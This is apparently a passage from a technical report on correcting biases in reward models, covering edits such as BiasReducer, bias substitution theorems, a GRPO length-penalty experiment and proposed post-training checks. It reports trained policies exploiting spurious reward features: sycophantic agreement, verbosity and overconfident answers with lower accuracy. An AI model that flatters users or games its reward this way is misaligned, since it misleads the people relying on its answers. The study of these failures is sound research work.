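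One comparison comes closer to that situation, using ordinary preference data to pick a single edit that is applied everywhere. The average gain on JudgeBiasBench was only 1.0 points, compared with 6.0 when BiasReducer chose one edit for each bias type. On RM-Bench-Hard, the single edit gained slightly more, 6.6 points against 6.2. The smaller gain on JudgeBiasBench may come partly from using the same edit for seven biases, but it suggests that much of the 6.0-point gain depends on seeing the test responses.

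#### Signs of overcorrection

Methods that penalise attractive features have an advantage on all three benchmarks. An edit of strength $\lambda$ multiplies the covariance between the score and the edited attribute by $1-\lambda$, so a strength above 1 reverses the original preference. The multi-edit version of one small Skywork model used a strength of 1.5 for length on Arena-StyleConflict. On the data used to find the edit's direction, the length edit alone would turn a preference for longer responses into a preference for shorter ones that is half as strong.

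The single-edit version gained 16.4 points for this model on the same benchmark, but only 4.0 when the researchers fixed the strength at 1. Three quarters of the gain came from correcting past the point where the covariance disappears. The stronger correction may be right for that dataset, but a benchmark in which people always prefer the shorter response can't show whether the model now undervalues good long answers.

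The same problem may explain why BiasReducer includes an edit for sycophancy even though Fein and colleagues found that sycophancy resists linear correction. An edit that penalises all agreement would pass JudgeBiasBench's one-directional test. Fein and colleagues also tested agreement with users who were right, and found that their correction reduced it.

#### A sycophancy edit tested on style

Liu and colleagues applied the sycophancy edit, one of the fixed edits, to all five models and measured its effect on Arena-StyleConflict, which concerns length and formatting. This happens to test transfer between families. The table compares the sycophancy edit with the edit that BiasReducer chose for each model on that benchmark.

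| Reward model | Gain from the sycophancy edit (points) | Gain from the chosen edit (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B | +6.1 | +16.4 |
| GRM-3B | +8.5 | +6.0 |
| Mistral-7B | −1.3 | +31.4 |
| InternLM2-7B | +0.3 | +16.3 |
| GRM-8B | +11.5 | +8.4 |
| Mean | +5.0 | +15.7 |

On average, the sycophancy edit achieved about a third of the gain from the edit chosen for the benchmark, but results differed sharply between models. It outperformed the chosen edit in the two GRM models and did almost nothing in Mistral and InternLM2. Sycophancy and style probably share a direction in some reward models and not in others, as one would expect from the overlap formula. A developer who ran this fold on only one model could therefore conclude that the method transfers well, as with GRM-8B, or not at all, as with Mistral-7B.

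## Testing each fold after a policy has been trained

Each fold tests a reward model on responses chosen in advance. A language model trained against that reward model will write different responses, and may rely on features that were rare in the test set or that nobody measured. Training against a reward model that did well in a fold can therefore still produce a worse language model.

Lamparth and colleagues call one form of this problem bias substitution, in which developers remove one bias from the reward and optimisation pushes the language model toward another.

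### Why the pressure moves

Policy training usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, known as the reference policy. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^\star(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Training multiplies the reference policy's probability of each response by a factor that grows with the response's reward. With $\beta = 1$, if one response scores 2 points more than another, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 7.4. The trained policy depends on both the reward and what the reference policy tends to write, but a fixed test set covers only the reward.

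Removing a bias can also give the remaining ones more weight. Suppose the reward is 0.6 times length, plus 0.3 times confidence, plus 0.6 times quality, and the three features are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. The reward's standard deviation is 0.9. Many training methods divide rewards by their standard deviation, which gives confidence an effective weight of 0.33. Without the length term, the standard deviation is 0.67 and the effective weight of confidence rises to 0.45. The weight of quality rises by the same proportion, so the policy may improve and become overconfident at the same time.

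Features can also change together in the policy's writing. A policy that learns to be brief may drop its hedges and sound more certain, even if confidence earns no reward.

### Sorting the outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues compare two policies with the same starting point, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. They classify the correction by the change in true quality and by whether any spurious feature changed, other than the one the correction targeted:

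| True quality | Other spurious features unchanged | At least one changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | Silent non-op | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

A separate label, audit-distribution sensitivity, applies when the outcome depends on which data the developers used to build the correction. For example, a length correction estimated from human preferences may lead to a different outcome than one estimated from an AI judge's preferences.

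In this scheme, any change in another spurious feature counts as substitution, even a fall. That doesn't suit a fold, because developers hope the withheld bias will fall. If a method developed on length made the policy's answers better and less sycophantic, the table would class it as a contaminated success. Developers should therefore record the direction of each change and count only harmful changes as substitution.

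### Why a fixed test set can't settle it

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the audit distribution can reliably separate successful mitigation, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. Their proof uses three abstract features, which could be length, confidence and quality. The reward is the sum of all three, although only quality matters, and the correction removes length.

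They then consider four reference policies that differ only in how these features occur together. Rewarding length also increases whatever tends to accompany length, so removing that reward takes the increase away. With $\beta = 1$, the average of each other feature falls by its correlation with length. The results are as follows, where 0.25 could be any value between 0 and 0.5:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
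|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the audit responses are the same in all four cases, so every score based on them is also the same, even if the developers know the true quality of each audit response.

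In the substitution case, confidence falls, which few people would call a new bias. The proof also works if only a rise counts as substitution, because changing the correlation between confidence and length to −0.5 makes confidence rise by 0.5 and doesn't affect the change in quality.

A second theorem shows that measuring true quality and every listed spurious feature in both policies' responses is always enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since these measurements define the outcomes. In practice, it is difficult to measure true quality and to know which features to list.

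### What the theorems mean for a fold

Scoring several families doesn't avoid the first theorem, which already covers tests that use every listed feature. Lamparth and colleagues warn that neither adding a sycophancy subset to a length benchmark nor holding out some of the audit data removes the problem. A full rotation on fixed pairs has the same limitation.

The fold's own result is still valid despite the theorem. If a method trained without sycophancy data makes a reward model less responsive to flattery in the test pairs, that held-out gain is real, though it doesn't guarantee a better policy. The theorem proves that counterexamples exist but doesn't show how often fixed tests mislead. It also matters less for a judge that grades finished answers and never supplies a training reward.

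There is some evidence that the gap matters in practice. Lamparth and colleagues cite a comparison in which the policy trained with the highest-scoring reward model on RewardBench was the weakest.

The theorems rest on several assumptions:

- Training reaches the best policy for the given reward and penalty. Real training usually stops earlier, so the changes may be smaller or follow a different pattern.
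- Rewards and features are bounded on the reference policy's responses, and no feature is an exact combination of the others.
- Each feature can vary while the others stay fixed. This is only roughly true of counts such as exclamation marks.
- Average changes are enough to describe the outcome. If a policy flatters users more on half its prompts and less on the other half, the average may not move.

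The first theorem also assumes that the audit responses come from a different distribution than the reference policy's. If they are samples from that policy and $\beta$ is known, developers can reweight them to estimate what the optimised policy would write. Rewritten benchmark pairs are not samples from the reference policy.

The second theorem covers only the features on the list. The withheld family in a rotation is always on that list because the developers wrote a test for it. To look for unexpected substitution, they also need to measure features outside all the families, such as confidence.

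### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues demonstrated substitution by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). This reinforcement learning method samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The scores came from a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, minus a penalty for length:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens in } y}{100}.$$

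They set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 or 8 and, for each value, trained four models with different random seeds for 600 steps. The table compares the averages with no penalty ($\lambda = 0$) and with the strongest penalty ($\lambda = 8$). TriviaQA consists of trivia questions that the model answers in its own words.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
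| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the damage.

This resembles a test that trains on length and withholds confidence and sycophancy. One withheld bias got worse and the other stayed about the same, but a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the debiasing worked.

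The experiment clearly shows harm, but it is weaker evidence that pressure on confidence caused it. Confidence rose by only 0.04, while TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points. Shorter answers may also leave less room to recall facts or work toward an answer, which would matter less on multiple-choice questions. By the definitions in the table of outcomes, the result is harmful substitution because confidence changed. It would have been overcorrection if confidence had stayed the same.

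The penalty was also severe. At $\lambda = 8$, it subtracted 8 points for an extra 100 tokens, near the top of the range that Zhou and colleagues found for the average gap between better and worse responses. Lamparth and colleagues chose the penalty in advance instead of estimating how much the reward model favoured length.

### Two published corrections under best-of-N

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published length corrections on five reward models. One was the linear probe from Fein and colleagues, which mostly did well in best-of-64 selection. The other, by Huang and colleagues, fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the scores.

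On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended prompts, the curve correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. These correlations were calculated across responses to all prompts, whereas best-of-N selection compares only responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, all four newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, three of them with a stronger correlation than before. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five models favoured longer answers after the correction, and the four newer ones had stronger correlations than before.

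Pooled and within-prompt correlations between reward and length can differ because some prompts call for longer answers. Suppose a reward model gives higher scores to essays than to one-line factual answers, but gives the higher score to the shorter of two essays on the same subject. The pooled correlation is positive, and a correction that removes it will strengthen the bias toward short essays.

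The effects on quality were mixed. The length-controlled win rate fell below its baseline for two reward models and improved for two others, and accuracy on the math problems dropped by 3.6 points for one model. The researchers did not measure other biases in this test, so they can't tell whether the failures were overcorrection or substitution.

### What 30 papers measured

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning and found none with enough evidence to establish successful mitigation:

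| Evidence | Works |
|---|---|
| True reward fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Policy improved, but without the required measurements of other biases | 12 |
| No measurement of the change in true reward after optimisation | 13 |

The five include the methods of Huang and colleagues and of Fein and colleagues because of the new best-of-N tests. Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both the linear-probe study and the review, in which they hold their own earlier work to the same standard. None of the 30 works measured confidence in the optimised policy's responses.

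The survey sets a demanding standard, requiring a stated list of spurious features and a measurement of each one after optimisation, so its results don't show that the other 25 methods failed. They do show that the published record isn't enough to establish how common substitution is.

### A correction that reduced two biases

The policy-training results for BiasReducer, which edits a reward model's last layer, are more encouraging. Liu and colleagues trained two language models with GRPO, using either the original Mistral-7B reward model or a version with up to four edits. After 80 rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 evaluated the responses to 100 new prompts, rating each one's quality from 1 to 10 and judging whether it was unnecessarily verbose or sycophantic.

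| Policy | Training reward | Quality | Verbose (%) | Sycophantic (%) | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 4.24 | 53 | 6 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 74 | 8 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 58 | 4 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (before training) | 3.85 | 66 | 6 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 70 | 11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 55 | 3 | 291 |

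The edited reward reduced verbosity by 15 or 16 points compared with the original. Sycophancy also fell, while quality rose for Qwen and barely changed for Llama. Each condition had one training run, and the sycophancy figures are small. Qwen gave eight sycophantic responses with the original reward and four with the edited one, a difference that could easily be chance.

Best-of-N selection gave similar results for verbosity. With 256 candidates per prompt, the edited reward lowered the share of verbose responses from 65% to 59% for Qwen and from 74% to 62% for Llama, and quality scores rose slightly. Liu and colleagues say that sycophancy also fell with best-of-N selection, but they report sycophancy figures only for trained policies.

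Verbosity and sycophancy are both among BiasReducer's named attributes, so these results don't test transfer to a withheld family. They also omit the features that showed the most worrying changes in the length-penalty experiment. Claude's instructions included a check for unsupported confidence, but the paper reports no results for it. The paper also doesn't test factual accuracy. It relies on the judge's overall rating, which could miss a confident factual error.

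The two experiments may differ because their reward models had different amounts of bias to remove. The original Mistral reward lengthened Qwen's answers by 57 words, and the edit reversed most of that increase. Lamparth and colleagues applied a large penalty to a reward model that its developers had already worked to correct. Both teams used the same Llama model as a policy, so testing the BiasReducer version on TriviaQA would be a simple way to compare them.

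### A check for each fold

Developers should run the policy check after finalizing each fold's settings and testing the fold on fixed pairs. They should not use the policy check's results to change the method.

1. Collect the reward models to compare: the five fold versions, the uncorrected baseline, a version developed with all five families, and a control with the same training but no bias data.
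2. Choose at least two reference policies from different model families, because the same correction can help one policy and harm another.
3. Optimise each policy against each reward model, by best-of-N selection or training. Keep the prompts, the number of steps and the penalty for drift the same.
4. Measure the withheld family, the other four families, and at least one feature outside them, such as confidence.
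5. Measure correctness with questions that have known answers, including some that the policy must answer in its own words. For open-ended prompts, use a judge that played no part in the reward.
6. Compare each fold version with the baseline, the control and the policy before optimisation, and report results for each reference policy separately.

With eight reward models and two policies, this takes 16 training runs. Repeating each with four random seeds takes 64.

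The withheld bias may look different in a policy's responses than in the fold's test pairs:

| Withheld family | What to measure after optimisation |
|---|---|
| Length | Word count, unnecessary detail and missing content |
| Formatting | Lists, headings, bold type and emojis |
| Sycophancy | Unearned praise, and agreement with both right and wrong suggestions from users |
| Position | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions with the correct option in each place |
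| Self-preference | How closely responses resemble those of the judge's own model, or of a model the reward overrates |

Position bias needs separate treatment when a generative judge supplies the reward, because a policy usually can't control whether the judge reads its answer first or second. If developers randomise the order, position bias mostly adds noise to the reward, so it may mainly slow learning rather than give the policy a visible habit.

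Held-out gain and the transfer ratio are calculated as before, with bias measured by how often the feature appears after optimisation. Suppose, using invented figures, that 12% of responses are sycophantic after training on the baseline reward, 9% after training on the sycophancy fold's reward, and 4% when development included sycophancy. The held-out gain is 3 points, the in-family gain is 8 points and the transfer ratio is 0.38. The method would fail the check despite this gain if TriviaQA accuracy fell by 10 points in the policy trained on the fold's reward.

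A correction can appear to reduce bias just by shrinking the reward scores. Halving every score leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, but in training with a fixed penalty it has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. The policy then moves less, so every bias that training would have increased grows less, including the withheld one. Developers should report the standard deviation of the scores before and after the correction, and ideally rescale the corrected scores to match the original standard deviation.

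Lamparth and colleagues suggest counting a change only if it exceeds its margin of error. If nothing had changed and the tests were independent, checking six features at the 95% level would still give at least one false alarm about 26% of the time. They accept extra false alarms because they consider missing a substitution worse.

If correctness falls, developers can repeat the check with the correction at, say, 25%, 50% and 75% of its full strength. An improvement over the uncorrected reward at any of these strengths suggests that the full correction was too strong. If none of them helps, the correction has probably removed something useful. These results help explain the failure, but developers still need to test the best strength on a new family.

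### A cheaper version

Best-of-N selection takes much less compute because all the reward models can share the same candidates. With 500 prompts and 16 responses per prompt from each of two policies, developers generate 16,000 responses once. The eight reward models then score all of them and together select at most 8,000 for closer evaluation. Simple scripts can measure length and formatting, but sycophancy, confidence and correctness require a judge or an answer key.

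Using fewer prompts saves money but makes uncommon biases hard to measure. With independent samples, detecting a fall in sycophancy from 8% to 4% with 80% probability takes about 550 prompts per condition, so even 500 would be slightly too few for a difference like the one in Qwen.

The same candidates allow a rough estimate of what training would do. If $y_1,\dots,y_N$ are responses from the reference policy to one prompt, developers can give each the weight

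$$w_k = \frac{\exp(r(x,y_k)/\beta)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(r(x,y_j)/\beta)}$$

and take the weighted average of each feature. This works poorly when one response gets nearly all the weight. The quantity $1/\sum_k w_k^2$ shows how many responses effectively contribute. Suppose three of four responses score 0 and the fourth scores 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the effective number is 1.9. With $\beta = 0.02$, the value in the length-penalty experiment, it is almost exactly 1, so the estimate is no better than picking the top response.

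Both shortcuts can only use responses that the reference policy already produces, but training can make very rare responses common. Failure in best-of-N selection is therefore a good reason to reject a correction, while success is weaker evidence that the correction works. A team that can do only a few training runs could test the fold with the worst best-of-N result and the baseline reward, each with both reference policies, for four runs in total.
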